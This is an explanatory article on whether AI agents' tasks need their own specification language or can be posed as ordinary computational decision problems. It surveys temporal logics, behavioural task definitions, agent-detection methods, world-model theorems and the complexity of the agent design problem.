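# Do AI agents' tasks need their own specification language, or are they ordinary computational decision problems?

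## What do "decision problem", "agent" and "specification language" mean here?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to complete a task. Examples include a warehouse robot and a language model that books travel through a web browser. Someone has to tell the agent what to achieve, and when mistakes would be serious, they may want to say it in a notation exact enough for a machine to check. Computer science already has an exact and very general concept of a problem, called a decision problem, which is a yes-or-no question about any input that can be written down. Researchers disagree about whether this concept and the notations that go with it are enough for agents.

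One view is that agents' tasks are ordinary decision problems. An agent is a program, a finite text can describe its surroundings, and "could any agent do this job here?" is a yes-or-no question. The computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Paul Dunne come closest to this view. In *On the Computational Complexity of Designing Bounded Agents*, Laurence, Dunne and Wooldridge (2003) start from descriptions of an environment and a task, and ask whether some agent is certain to carry out the task there. If the answer is yes, the agent itself is the proof. The approach is still in use. *Creating Teams of Simple Agents for Specified Tasks* (2022) proves that checking and designing teams of agents is intractable even when the agents move and sense without error. No single author states the whole view, including the claim that agents need no language of their own. It is a reconstruction from how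 these researchers work, and Wooldridge's thesis fits it poorly. He found there that neither AI's logics of belief and desire nor the temporal logics of mainstream computer science were ideal for modelling systems of many agents, and he drew on both to build something else.

The opposing view, also pieced together from separate papers, is that stating what an agent should achieve takes concepts that the classical theory lacks. Baral and Zhao (2006), in *Goal Specification, Non-determinism and Quantifying over Policies*, studied the logics in which planning researchers write goals for robots. They proved that once an action can have more than one outcome, the standard logics cannot express some intelligible goals, such as "try your best", and they proposed a richer logic. Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues (2016), in *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory*, argue that AI has no general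 theory of tasks and should ground one in the physical world rather than in computer science. Neither argument depends on agents doing anything that a computer cannot do.

### Decision problems

A standard example of a decision problem, used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, is whether a given number is prime. If numbers are written in binary, the problem is the infinite set of strings that represent primes: 10, 11, 101, 111, 1011 and so on. A question about a single number, such as "Is 91 prime?", is an instance of the problem. A machine decides the problem if it halts on every string, accepting those in the set and rejecting all others.

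The definition covers anything one can write down, since graphs, logical formulas and floor plans can all be encoded as strings. The choice of encoding matters because the theory measures difficulty against the length of the input. For example, trial division tests whether a number is prime by trying every smaller number as a divisor, so the steps it needs grow in proportion to the number. The size of the number grows exponentially with its count of digits, and 60 binary digits are enough to write a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. Trial division therefore takes exponential time in the number of digits. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena did not publish their test for primes, whose running time grows as a polynomial in the number of digits, until 2004.

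Three classes of decision problem come up repeatedly in work on agents:

- P holds the problems that a machine can decide in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input.
- NP holds the problems for which a machine can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time, however hard the proof was to find.
- PSPACE holds the problems that a machine can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

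P lies inside NP, and NP lies inside PSPACE. Most researchers expect all three to differ, but nobody has proved it. A problem is "complete" for NP or PSPACE if it belongs to the class and one can efficiently rewrite every other problem in the class as an instance of it, so the complete problems are the hardest in the class.

A decision problem has a yes-or-no answer, but often one wants an object, such as a factor of a number, a route, or a working agent. Finding such an object is a search problem, and Goldreich (2012), in *Invitation to Complexity Theory*, treats searching and deciding as two fundamental types of computational task. Yes-or-no answers can often be used to find the object. Suppose a machine will answer only the question "does x have a divisor between 2 and y?", for any x and y. Halving the range with each question finds the smallest divisor of x above 1 after about as many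 questions as x has binary digits. Dividing x by that divisor and repeating the process gives the full factorisation. A decision problem can also concern what a player could do against every possible reply. One of the encyclopedia's opening examples is whether White has a winning strategy from a given position on an n-by-n chessboard.

In decision theory, a "decision problem" is a table whose rows are the actions open to someone, whose columns are the ways the world might be, and whose cells are outcomes. Thoma, who traces the format to Savage's work of 1954, gives the example of a person wondering whether to live on a boat that may or may not be seaworthy. What the person should do depends on what they prefer, and preferences over options are the central subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*. "Choice problem" fits this sense better, so from here on "decision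 problem" means a set of strings. The two senses are easy to mix up because writers on agents use both. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian treat each letter that arrives at a mail-sorting machine as a separate decision problem, meaning a choice of bin.

### Agents, environments, runs and policies

Definitions of "agent" differ. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), in *Intelligent Agents*, define it as a computer system that can act on its own in some environment to meet objectives that someone has delegated to it. Thórisson and colleagues include the body, with its sensors and motors, in the agent as well as the controller. Russell and Subramanian require only a physical entity that one chooses to view in terms of its perceptions and actions, and they leave open whether it thinks. Their minimal definition, in which an agent receives observations and returns actions,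 is enough for most purposes.

The environment is whatever the agent acts on. For a robot that carries parcels from a mail room, along a corridor, to an office, the environment has a finite set of states (which room the robot is in), one of which is the starting state, and a finite set of actions (forward, back, wait). It also has a rule for what happens next. In the model that Laurence and colleagues use, the rule takes the whole history so far, plus an action, and returns the set of states that may follow. If that set ever has more than one member, the environment is non-deterministic. For example, the office door may stick, so that "forward" from the corridor sometimes leads to the office and sometimes leaves the robot where it is. Laurence and colleagues give the rule as the description of a Turing machine with a limit on its running time, which makes the entire environment a finite string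 that another program can read. Russell and Subramanian add a filter between the state and the agent, since a robot seldom perceives everything relevant about where it is.

A run is one possible history of states and actions: mail room, forward, corridor, forward, corridor again (the door stuck), forward, office. A run may end or go on forever. Because the door can stick, the same robot has many possible runs, and a guarantee about its behaviour normally covers all of them.

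A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action. Baral and Zhao's policies depend only on the current state. Laurence and colleagues begin with agents whose action may depend on the entire run, and call an agent "reactive" if its action depends only on the latest state. A robot in the corridor that has to shuttle back and forth should go forward if it came from the mail room and back if it came from the office, and no rule based only on its being in the corridor can do both. A designer can fix this by adding the direction of travel to the state, which moves the memory from the agent into the description of the environment.

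A task is an environment together with a condition for success. Laurence and colleagues describe two basic forms. An achievement task lists good states and requires every run to pass through one of them within a set number of steps. A maintenance task lists bad states and requires every run to avoid them all. Other writers use the term differently. Russell and Subramanian use "task environment" to mean an environment plus a utility function, which assigns a number to each history. For Thórisson and colleagues, a task is a problem that someone has assigned to an agent, and how they communicated it is part of the assignment.

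Russell and Subramanian also separate the agent function from the agent program. The function gives the agent's action after each sequence of observations, and the program is the code that produces this behaviour on a particular machine. Every program implements some agent function, but a great many agent functions can't be implemented by any program on a given machine. Their example is tournament chess on a personal computer. A program that searches the game to its end and picks the best move in every position computes perfect play by the usual standard, but it will lose on time. The agent function it actually implements includes doing nothing for almost the whole game. So they call an agent function "feasible" for a machine only if some program on that machine produces each action when it is due. Computability requires only that the answer arrive eventually, so far more functions are computable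 than feasible.

*Lifeworld Analysis* makes the same separation for policies, treating a policy as a model of how an agent behaves and leaving out the computation behind the behaviour. Laurence and colleagues point out that an agent which exists in principle may need too much memory for anyone to build it. A specification can therefore constrain the function, as in "Be in the office by noon", or the program, as in "Fit in eight megabytes". Two programs with identical behaviour can differ in whether they meet the memory limit.

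### Specification languages

A specification language is a notation with exact meaning for stating what a system must do, without saying how. The usual reason for wanting one, given by Fisher in *Agent Deliberation in an Executable Temporal Framework*, is that designers can state an agent's behaviour exactly and then verify that any implementation has the properties they asked for. The expressive power of a language is the set of conditions that its formulas can state.

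The standard candidates for agents' specification languages are temporal logics, which describe how things change over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* distinguishes models in which time is a line from models in which it is a tree, with a fixed past and several possible futures. Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats time as a line, and its formulas use four operators to describe a single run. Branching-time logic (CTL*) keeps those four and adds two path quantifiers, A and E, which range over the futures that branch from a given state. The definitions below follow Baral and Zhao and the lecture slides *Temporal Logics*.

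| Expression | When it is true | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
| next p | p holds in the following state | One step from now, the robot is in the corridor. |
| always p | p holds now and in every later state | The battery is never flat. |
| eventually p | p holds now or in some later state | The parcel reaches the office. |
| p until q | q holds at some point, and p holds in every state before that | The robot grips the parcel until it is in the office. |
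| A (on every path) | the condition holds on all futures from here | Whatever happens from here, the robot stays off the stairs. |
| E (on some path) | the condition holds on at least one future from here | From here there is a way to reach the charger. |

These pieces can be combined: "On every path, always, on some path, eventually at the charger" means that the robot never enters a place with no way back to the charger. One cannot tell whether this is true by watching a single run. Neither A nor E refers to a policy, so "On some path the parcel reaches the office" means only that the parcel could get there, even if the robot has no way to ensure it. Baral and Zhao's proof about trying one's best relies on this difference between what could happen and what the robot can ensure.

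### Four things the question could mean

The textbook section *Designing Agents*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, notes that people typically give tasks only informally, such as "deliver parcels promptly when they arrive". A first attempt in LTL might require that whenever a parcel arrives, the robot eventually delivers it. A robot that delivers every parcel a year late satisfies this formula. One might draw several quite different conclusions from this failure, and the claim that agents need a distinct language could mean any of them.

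1. Agents compute what other programs cannot. This is a claim about computability. To establish it, someone would have to exhibit a function that an agent computes and no Turing machine does. Nothing about late parcels points that way.

2. Agents' tasks cannot be expressed in existing notations. This is a claim about expressive power, always relative to a particular notation, and it can be true of tasks that pose no difficulty for computation. On a finite map there are only finitely many policies that go by the current state, so a program can compare the robot's policy with every alternative and report whether the robot tried its best, although by Baral and Zhao's result CTL* has no formula for that condition.

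3. The tasks can be expressed, but only clumsily. LTL can state "within 500 steps", if the writer is willing to spell out that delivery happens now, or next, or next after next, and so on 500 times. The textbook asks for more than that from a good representation: it should be compact and natural, and a small change in the task should make only a small change in the text. Going from 500 steps to 600 adds a hundred clauses.

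4. Nobody knows what to write. How soon is "promptly"? No operator supplies the number, and a more powerful logic would not supply it either. Goldreich describes complexity theory as the study of problems whose statement already contains all the information that the answer needs. An instruction to be prompt fails that condition until somebody decides what it means.

Some of the apparent disagreement between the two positions comes from confusing these four questions. Wooldridge and Dunne's method shows that one can pose many agent tasks as decision problems once the environment and the condition for success are written down, but that condition may be hard to write or unknown. A proof that some logic has no formula for a given condition is not evidence that agents can compute more than computers can. The following sections answer the questions separately.

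## If an agent is a computational device, are its tasks ordinary computations?

The case for treating agents' tasks like any other program's rests on a short argument:

1. An AI agent is a computer running a program.
2. Every requirement on a program is a condition on its input-output behaviour, that is, on which outputs it gives for which inputs.
3. So an agent's task is an ordinary computational problem.

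The first premise, that an agent is a computational device, is close enough to the truth. In a robot, only the controller runs a program, but a designer can count the rest of the body as part of the environment. The agent is then a program that receives sensor readings and returns motor commands.

To reach its conclusion, the argument also needs the premise that someone can write down a description of the environment, as Laurence and colleagues do. We can check a sorting program by comparing the list it returned with the list it received. But a delivery robot's motor commands, even combined with its sensor readings, may not show whether the parcel reached the office. We also have to know how the building responds to the commands, since the door may have stuck.

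"Ordinary" could also mean two things here. It could mean that a Turing machine could do whatever the agent's program does, which the first premise already guarantees. Or it could mean that the concepts people use to state other programs' requirements are enough for agents. The argument doesn't support this second claim, because what a thing is made of doesn't determine the terms needed to state its requirement. A running sorting program is a pattern of voltages in a chip, but its requirement doesn't mention voltages. The requirement is that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times, in ascending order, and a clerk sorting index cards can meet it too. A chess program on the same chip has a requirement that uses the word "checkmate".

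The neuroscientist David Marr argued that one can study a process such as vision at three levels, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) connects these levels to agents. The computational level covers what the process computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the steps it takes, and the hardware level covers the physical machinery. Merge sort and insertion sort, for instance, compute the same thing in different steps. Specifications belong at the computational level. Saying that an agent is a program running on a chip describes it only at the other two levels.

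### Judging an agent only by its behaviour

In *Formalizing Properties of Agents*, Goodwin (1993) adopted the second premise as a working rule. He wanted exact meanings for words that robot builders used loosely, such as "successful", "reactive" and "rational". He wrote his definitions in Z, a general-purpose software specification language based on set theory and logic, and added no special operators for agents.

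Goodwin describes behaviour with chronicles, which record the external state at each moment, including the position of the agent's body. A task consists of an environment, the possible starting states, and a way of evaluating the result. In the simplest case, the evaluation is a set of desired chronicles, and an agent succeeds if the chronicle it produces belongs to the set. For "put block A on block B", the set contains every chronicle that starts correctly and ends with A on B. Adding a 5 pm deadline removes the chronicles that finish later. For a thermostat, the set might contain the chronicles in which the room stays between 20 and 22 degrees.

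The rule for what happens next in Goodwin's environments always returns a single state, so he puts chance in the state itself, as a hidden list of how every future coin flip will land. He asks the reader to imagine that someone wrote this list at the beginning of time. The agent cannot see the list and the task cannot refer to it. Fixing the list in advance makes it possible to compare two agents under exactly the same coin-flip outcomes.

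Goodwin also borrowed a distinction from program verification. A program is partially correct if it never gives a wrong answer, and totally correct if it also always stops with an answer. A robot that never moves does nothing wrong with the blocks, but it never stacks them. Goodwin counted only the equivalent of total correctness as success.

Judging an agent by behaviour alone rules out some tasks. If a robot is told to go outside and find out whether it is raining, an observer can watch it get wet but, as Goodwin points out, cannot tell from this whether the robot believes that it is raining. He replaces the task with "go outside and open your umbrella if it is raining", which an observer can check. Any task whose success depends on what the agent believes, knows or intends needs a similar replacement, which may not be equivalent to the original. For example, a robot that correctly detects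 the rain but has a jammed umbrella fails Goodwin's version. People care about some of the excluded requirements, such as "never assert what you believe to be false". This relates assertions to beliefs, so a rule about assertions alone would be a different requirement.

Goodwin's definition of a task also leaves out limits on the agent's memory, since a chronicle records only external states. It leaves out conditions that depend on what the agent could have done instead, too. So the second premise is not true of every requirement. It is not true of every requirement on ordinary programs either, since programmers often require a sorting program to finish within a certain number of comparisons.

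These requirements can be stated exactly even if one rejects the premise. Goodwin counts an agent as "rational" if it chooses the commands that it predicts will achieve its goals, which is a condition on its internal model of the world. He chose to leave such conditions out of his definition of success, though he could have written them in Z. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) describes a way to check, in principle, whether a machine's internal states serve as beliefs about the hidden facts in a choice problem, and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs. The check requires a model of the machine and of the problem. A designer could use it to require that a robot's internal state represent the rain.

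Goodwin did not expect anyone to write tasks as sets of chronicles, and the set for the block task is infinite. His framework is good evidence that a general-purpose language can express many agents' tasks, but it doesn't show whether that language is convenient for specifying them.

### One system, two descriptions

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) treat "agent" and "device" as two ways of describing the same system, whereas someone defending a special vocabulary might argue that agents are a different kind of thing from other devices. They start from two strategies for prediction that the philosopher Daniel Dennett identified. In the physical stance, one predicts a system from the laws of physics and its physical make-up. In the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

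A falling stone is easier to predict with Newton's laws than by supposing that it wants to reach the ground, because that supposition would not explain why its path is a parabola. The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program, is easier to predict by supposing that it wants to win at go. That description is short, while a mechanical description of the network is an enormous list of numbers. A thermostat is about equally easy to describe either way.

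To make this exact, Orseau and colleagues define a device description as a rule that gives the probability of each output, given the inputs and outputs so far. An agent description names a function that the system optimises. One then works out which actions are best for that function in the environment, and allows for some rate of mistakes. Let D be the probability of the observed outputs, averaged over the device descriptions under consideration, and let A be the same average over the agent descriptions. If the two kinds of description are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

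P(agent | observed behaviour) = A / (A + D)

The test case was a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, each move depended only on the previous move and the type of square in front. In the agent descriptions, the goal was one of the four balloons. The scores below are the negative natural logarithms of D and A, so a lower score means a better prediction.

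| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
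| Makes 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

For the direct path to the magenta balloon, the gap between the scores amounts to odds of more than 900 to 1 in favour of "agent". The experimenter could dictate the triangle's moves, so a path could be classified this way even if no goal-seeking program produced it. The classification also depends on which descriptions the observer considers. In the fifth row, the agent score of 30.30 comes from a model in which the goal can change along the way. With a fixed goal, the agent score was 92.14, and the device description scored better.

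Orseau and colleagues also consider an observer who treats every possible program as a device description and gives shorter programs more weight. One of those programs is a planner that finds the best actions for any given goal, so the agent description can be shorter than the best device description by at most the planner's length, however complicated the behaviour. They suggest also penalising slow programs, which weakens this result. Any computable system's behaviour can therefore be described without mentioning goals, although describing it in terms of goals can save a lot of space and calculation.

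The comparison is incomplete for specifications, though, because a device description covers what one system does, while a requirement has to cover every acceptable system. Many different networks play go well. Specifying the task as one network's input-output mapping would wrongly exclude the others, while "win the game" covers them all.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Orseau and colleagues look only at what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves optimally for stopping the water, but only by accident. Kenton and colleagues also point out that a single left-or-right choice is already too short for a description in terms of goals to compress. They instead define an agent causally, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. The rock is not an agent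 by this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their example is a mouse on the middle square of three, with ice on the floor. The mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If an experimenter lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start choosing left, and this change of policy makes it an agent.

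By this definition, a thermostat on its own isn't an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, the training process is usually an agent, but the finished policy, once frozen, usually isn't. People still give frozen policies jobs to do. A delivery robot running one has a task in Laurence and colleagues' sense, and someone has to specify it. So whether a system needs a specification in terms of goals doesn't depend on whether it meets Kenton and colleagues' definition.

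Other researchers doubt that any such test is objective. Abel and colleagues argue that every verdict about agency depends on prior choices, such as where to draw the system's boundary and which goals count as meaningful. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the room to 20 degrees". Kenton and colleagues accept that their own verdicts depend on which variables the modeller includes. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) imagine a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so random wandering looks the same as an optimal search. They also ask whether a mouse that runs to the cheese wants that piece, any piece, or just to stop being hungry.

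These problems are serious for anyone trying to infer a system's goal from its behavior. Someone writing a specification can avoid most of them, because they start with the goal and check whether the system meets it. The last problem remains, because whoever writes "fetch cheese" still has to decide whether cream cheese counts.

### What behaviour implies about the inside

A purely behavioural requirement can restrict how a designer builds the inside of an agent. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model. By this they mean an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, the chances that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state.

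They define goals in linear temporal logic (LTL). A basic goal is a set of desired state-action pairs and a time to reach it: now, next or eventually. Basic goals can be combined into a sequence, and its number of steps is the goal's depth. A goal can also be a choice between sequences. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

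Specifying a sequence takes some care. "Eventually, be in the corridor and next in the office" is true of a delivery robot that fails at a sticking door fifty times before getting through. Richens and colleagues want the task to require success on the first try, so they use "until" and specify that the robot is not in the corridor until it is in the corridor and next in the office.

The theorem concerns an agent that, for every goal up to depth n, succeeds with at least (1 − δ) times the probability that the best possible policy would achieve. The environment must have finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent must observe its state fully. Then anyone who can query the agent's policy can calculate an estimate of each transition probability P, with an error of at most:

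√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If the door lets the robot through with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.06 at depth 101 and about 0.006 at depth 10,001. Even an agent with a high failure rate must encode accurate probabilities if the bound holds for deep enough goals.

In the proof, a questioner offers the agent choices. For example, the questioner tells the delivery robot to either begin with "wait" and then get through the door on at most r of its next ten tries, or begin with "forward" and then get through on more than r. When r is 7, the second option succeeds with probability 0.68, so an optimal robot begins with "forward". When r is 8, the first option succeeds with probability 0.62, so it begins with "wait". From this switch in first moves, the questioner can infer that the door opens about 80% of the time, without inspecting the robot's internals or watching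 it try the door. A robot that makes mistakes may switch a little early or late, which is why the error grows with δ.

The transition probabilities can't be inferred from an optimal policy if the agent cares only about the next step. Richens and colleagues show this by constructing a policy that is optimal for all such goals whatever the probabilities are. They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing for them. The estimates of the transition probabilities were still accurate on average, and they improved with the depth of goals the agents could handle, at about the rate the theorem would predict.

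Later work relaxes some of the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that cannot see the whole state. The paper also shows that, for agents that do not randomise, goals with only two alternative sequences are enough. But the extension to agents that cannot see the whole state holds only if the goals refer to the true state. If a robot's sensors return the same reading everywhere and its goals concern only those readings, it can be optimal without any model of the building. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) recovers a model of what the agent will observe, assuming one can reset the environment and question the agent repeatedly.

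How much information an agent must hold about its environment depends on how much it has to do. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) considers an agent that is optimal for a single reward function. If you know nothing about an environment with n states and m actions, learning which policy is optimal gives you n log m bits of information about it. For a robot with three rooms and three actions, that is under 5 bits, while specifying the exact transition probabilities would take infinitely many.

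None of these results determines how the agent organises the information. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. An endless look-up table could imitate a planning agent perfectly, as the forum post *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* notes, though memory limits rule one out in practice. A designer can therefore use behavioural requirements alone to ensure that a robot has information about its building, by demanding success at enough varied, multi-step goals, but has to ask separately for the information to be stored in a form people can inspect.

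Richens and colleagues state each goal in their theorem as an LTL formula, but they had to use probability theory to state the standard of competence, which is that the agent is at least (1 − δ) times as likely to succeed as the best policy. This standard compares the agent's policy with every other policy, while an LTL formula is true or false of a single run.

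## How is an agent's task turned into a yes-or-no problem, and how hard is it?

We can turn an agent's task into a decision problem by asking whether some agent is guaranteed to carry it out. Wooldridge (2000), in *The computational complexity of agent design problems*, called this the agent design problem. Each instance is a text describing one environment and one task, and the texts for which the answer is "yes" form a set of strings, just as the primes do.

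### The agent design problem

Laurence and colleagues describe an environment by its set of states E, its set of actions Ac, and a rule τ that gives the possible next states after a run and an action. An agent is any function from runs to actions, and it may stop only when no action is possible. A run can have at most |E| × |Ac| actions, the number of state-action pairs. For an achievement task with a set G of goal states, the answer is "yes" if some agent reaches a state in G within that limit on every run. For a maintenance task with a set B of bad states, the answer is "yes" if some agent avoids every state in B up to that limit on every run.

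The parcel robot has three states and three actions, so the cap is nine actions, and G contains only the office. If the office door always works, the answer is "yes", and an agent that always goes forward proves it. If the door may stick on any attempt, the answer is "no", because in one possible run it sticks every time. The rule lists possible outcomes without their probabilities, so the answer is the same whether the door sticks half the time or once in a thousand attempts.

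Now suppose the door never sticks more than twice in a row. The answer is again "yes", because the robot needs one action to reach the corridor and at most three attempts to open the door. This environment is history-dependent because what can happen next depends on the earlier attempts as well as on where the robot is.

### How hard the problem is

If the environment is history-independent, so that only the current state and the action matter, a short procedure finds the answer. It first marks the goal states. It then marks every state in which some action leads only to marked states, and repeats this step until nothing changes. The answer is "yes" exactly when the starting state is marked. In each state marked after the goal states, the agent should take the action that led to its being marked. With a working door, the procedure marks the office, then the corridor, then the mail room. With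 a door that may always stick, "forward" from the corridor can leave the agent in the corridor, which is unmarked, so the procedure stops after marking the office. Each round except the last marks at least one new state, so the work is polynomial in the number of states and actions.

This procedure fails in a history-dependent environment, where the same state may call for different actions at different times. Stewart (2003), in *The complexity of achievement and maintenance problems in agent-based systems*, treats the problem as a game. One player picks the agent's actions, and the other picks among the outcomes that the rule allows. The answer is "yes" if the first player has a winning strategy. A program can explore the lines of play one at a time and remember only the current one, so it needs only polynomial memory, even though there may be exponentially many lines. Stewart also proves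 that one can rewrite any polynomial-memory computation as a game of this kind. The problem is therefore PSPACE-complete.

If the environment is deterministic, the second player has no choices. A single list of actions then proves a "yes" answer, and anyone can check the list by following it, so the problem is in NP.

The table gives the results for achievement tasks. With capped runs, the results for maintenance tasks are the same.

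| Length of runs | Environment | What the agent's action may depend on | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped | History-independent | Whole run | In P |
| Capped | History-dependent, deterministic | Whole run | NP-complete |
| Capped | History-dependent, non-deterministic | Whole run | PSPACE-complete |
| Capped | History-dependent, deterministic | Current state only | NP-complete |
| Capped | History-dependent, non-deterministic | Current state only | Complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
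| No limit | History-dependent | Whole run | Undecidable, but a machine can confirm every "yes" |

The polynomial hierarchy is a series of complexity classes between P and PSPACE. In *Complexity and approximation studies of finding polynomially bounded length plans* (2003), Baral, Kreinovich and colleagues explain it through the quantifiers that precede a condition that can be checked in polynomial time. A problem in NP has the form "there is a u such that...". The second level contains problems of the form "there is a u such that for every v...". In PSPACE, "there is" and "for every" can alternate a polynomial number of times.

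These forms match the agents in the table. An agent that sees only the current state has one action per state, so the question is whether there is a list of actions such that every run reaches the goal. An agent that remembers the whole run can base each action on earlier outcomes, so the question is whether there is a first action such that, for every outcome, there is a second action, and so on until the goal is reached. For example, a robot that remembers which way a clerk in the mail room pointed can turn that way at a later fork in the corridor.

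An agent that chooses each action from the current state alone always has a short program, at worst a look-up table, but one that remembers its full history may need an exponentially long program. Laurence and colleagues therefore also studied agents that remember the last k states and actions, for a fixed k, and "oblivious" agents, which follow a fixed list of actions regardless of what they observe. Both kinds gave the same results as agents that see only the current state, so an agent is no easier to design when it ignores its observations.

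The difficulty also depends on how certain success must be. Stewart notes that if only one possible run has to reach the goal, the problem is NP-complete even in non-deterministic environments. All these results describe the worst case. They imply that no method is fast in every environment (assuming P ≠ NP, as most researchers do), but the problem may still be easy in some environments.

### Turning a formula into an environment

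The proof that design is NP-hard in deterministic environments starts from satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so if we can rewrite every formula as an agent's task, deciding whether an agent exists is at least as hard.

Laurence and colleagues' construction turns the formula "(x₁ or x₂) and not x₁" into an environment with four states (x₁, x₂, Goal and Fail) and two actions (true and false). The agent starts in state x₁, and either action leads to state x₂. The state after x₂ depends on both of the agent's actions, which serve as the values of the two variables. It is Goal if those values make the formula true and Fail otherwise, and the run then ends.

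| Action in state x₁ | Action in state x₂ | x₁ or x₂ | not x₁ | Final state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | Fail |
| true | false | true | false | Fail |
| false | true | true | true | Goal |
| false | false | false | true | Fail |

An agent reaches Goal exactly when its two actions satisfy the formula. Only one agent does, so the answer is "yes", and its actions give the solution x₁ = false, x₂ = true. If we add "and not x₂" to the formula, the third row also ends in Fail, so no agent can succeed and no choice of values satisfies the formula.

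A formula with 20 variables gives 22 states and the same two actions, but 1,048,576 possible lists of actions. The environment is small because the rule can depend on the history. We could remove this dependence by recording the earlier choices in the state, as in "x₁ was false, now choose x₂". The marking procedure would then work, but the environment would need 1,048,577 states. The procedure takes polynomial time in the length of this much longer description, so it doesn't give a fast method for satisfiability.

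### How the environment is written

The number of states is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. Stewart worked out the difficulty for every combination of states and actions in history-dependent, non-deterministic environments. He also closed gaps in earlier proofs, which had overlooked that the reduction must write out the program for τ. In the last column of his results, runs may last up to 2^b actions instead of b. He added this case because the condition in a maintenance task usually has to hold for a long time. For instance, a web crawler should never access data it has no clearance for.

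| States | Actions | Runs of up to b actions | Runs of up to 2^b actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any number | Trivial | Trivial |
| 2 | 1 | P-complete | DEXPTIME-complete |
| 2 | 2 or more | NP-complete | NEXPTIME-complete |
| 3 or more | 1 | co-NP-complete | co-NEXPTIME-complete |
| 3 or more | 2 or more | PSPACE-complete | NEXPSPACE-complete |

In co-NP, a machine can check a proposed proof of a "no" answer in polynomial time, as it can for a "yes" answer in NP. P-complete problems are the hardest in P. The last column lists the counterpart classes that allow exponential time or memory. Their complete problems provably have no polynomial-time method. Researchers expect the same of PSPACE-complete problems but haven't proved it.

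If there are only two states and one is the goal, an agent that has not yet succeeded has always been in the other state. It has nothing to react to, so a fixed list of actions is enough. With a third state, the environment can put the agent in either of two non-goal states at every step, and the agent may need a different action in each. Three states are already enough for the problem to reach its full difficulty, because the complexity comes from the program for τ, not from the list of states. The results hold even if this program must run in linear time.

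Stewart's distinction between b and 2^b depends on how the cap is encoded. He counts the number b towards the length of the input, so a cap of a million actions adds a million to it. In binary, the same cap takes only 20 digits, so runs can be exponentially longer than the text that describes them, as in the last column.

A compact notation can also make the problem hard in a history-independent environment. Baral and colleagues describe states by properties that are true or false, with rules such as "unlocking causes the door to be open if the robot has the key". Thirty doors that may be open or shut give more than a billion states, but a page of such rules covers them all. In this notation, deciding whether any plan of polynomial length reaches the goal is NP-complete, even if every action has one known outcome. If the description lists every state separately, the problem is in P. However,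 Lauer, Lin and Bercher studied plans that break large tasks into smaller ones, and found that some problems have more efficient algorithms on compact rules with variables than on the version that spells out every case.

Agents are like other subjects of complexity theory in this respect, because the difficulty of a problem about graphs or circuits also depends on how one writes them down.

### Tasks without a time limit

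If there is no cap on the length of runs, no program can solve the design problem in general. The proof uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program. Suppose an environment ignores the agent, simulates some program one step at a time, and enters a special state if the program stops. If the task is to reach that state, an agent succeeds exactly when the program stops, and if the task is to avoid it, exactly when the program runs forever. A program that solved the design problem for either kind of task would therefore solve the halting problem.

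Achievement tasks with no limit on the number of actions are still recursively enumerable, which means that a machine can confirm every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". The machine solves the problem with a cap of one action, then two, then three, and stops when it finds a successful agent. This works because any agent that is certain to reach the goal is certain to reach it by some fixed time. If there were no such time, the agent would have arbitrarily long runs that miss the goal. Each action has finitely many outcomes, so at every step at least one outcome would also lead to arbitrarily long runs that miss the goal. Always following such an outcome would produce an endless run that never reaches the goal, so the agent would not be certain to reach it.

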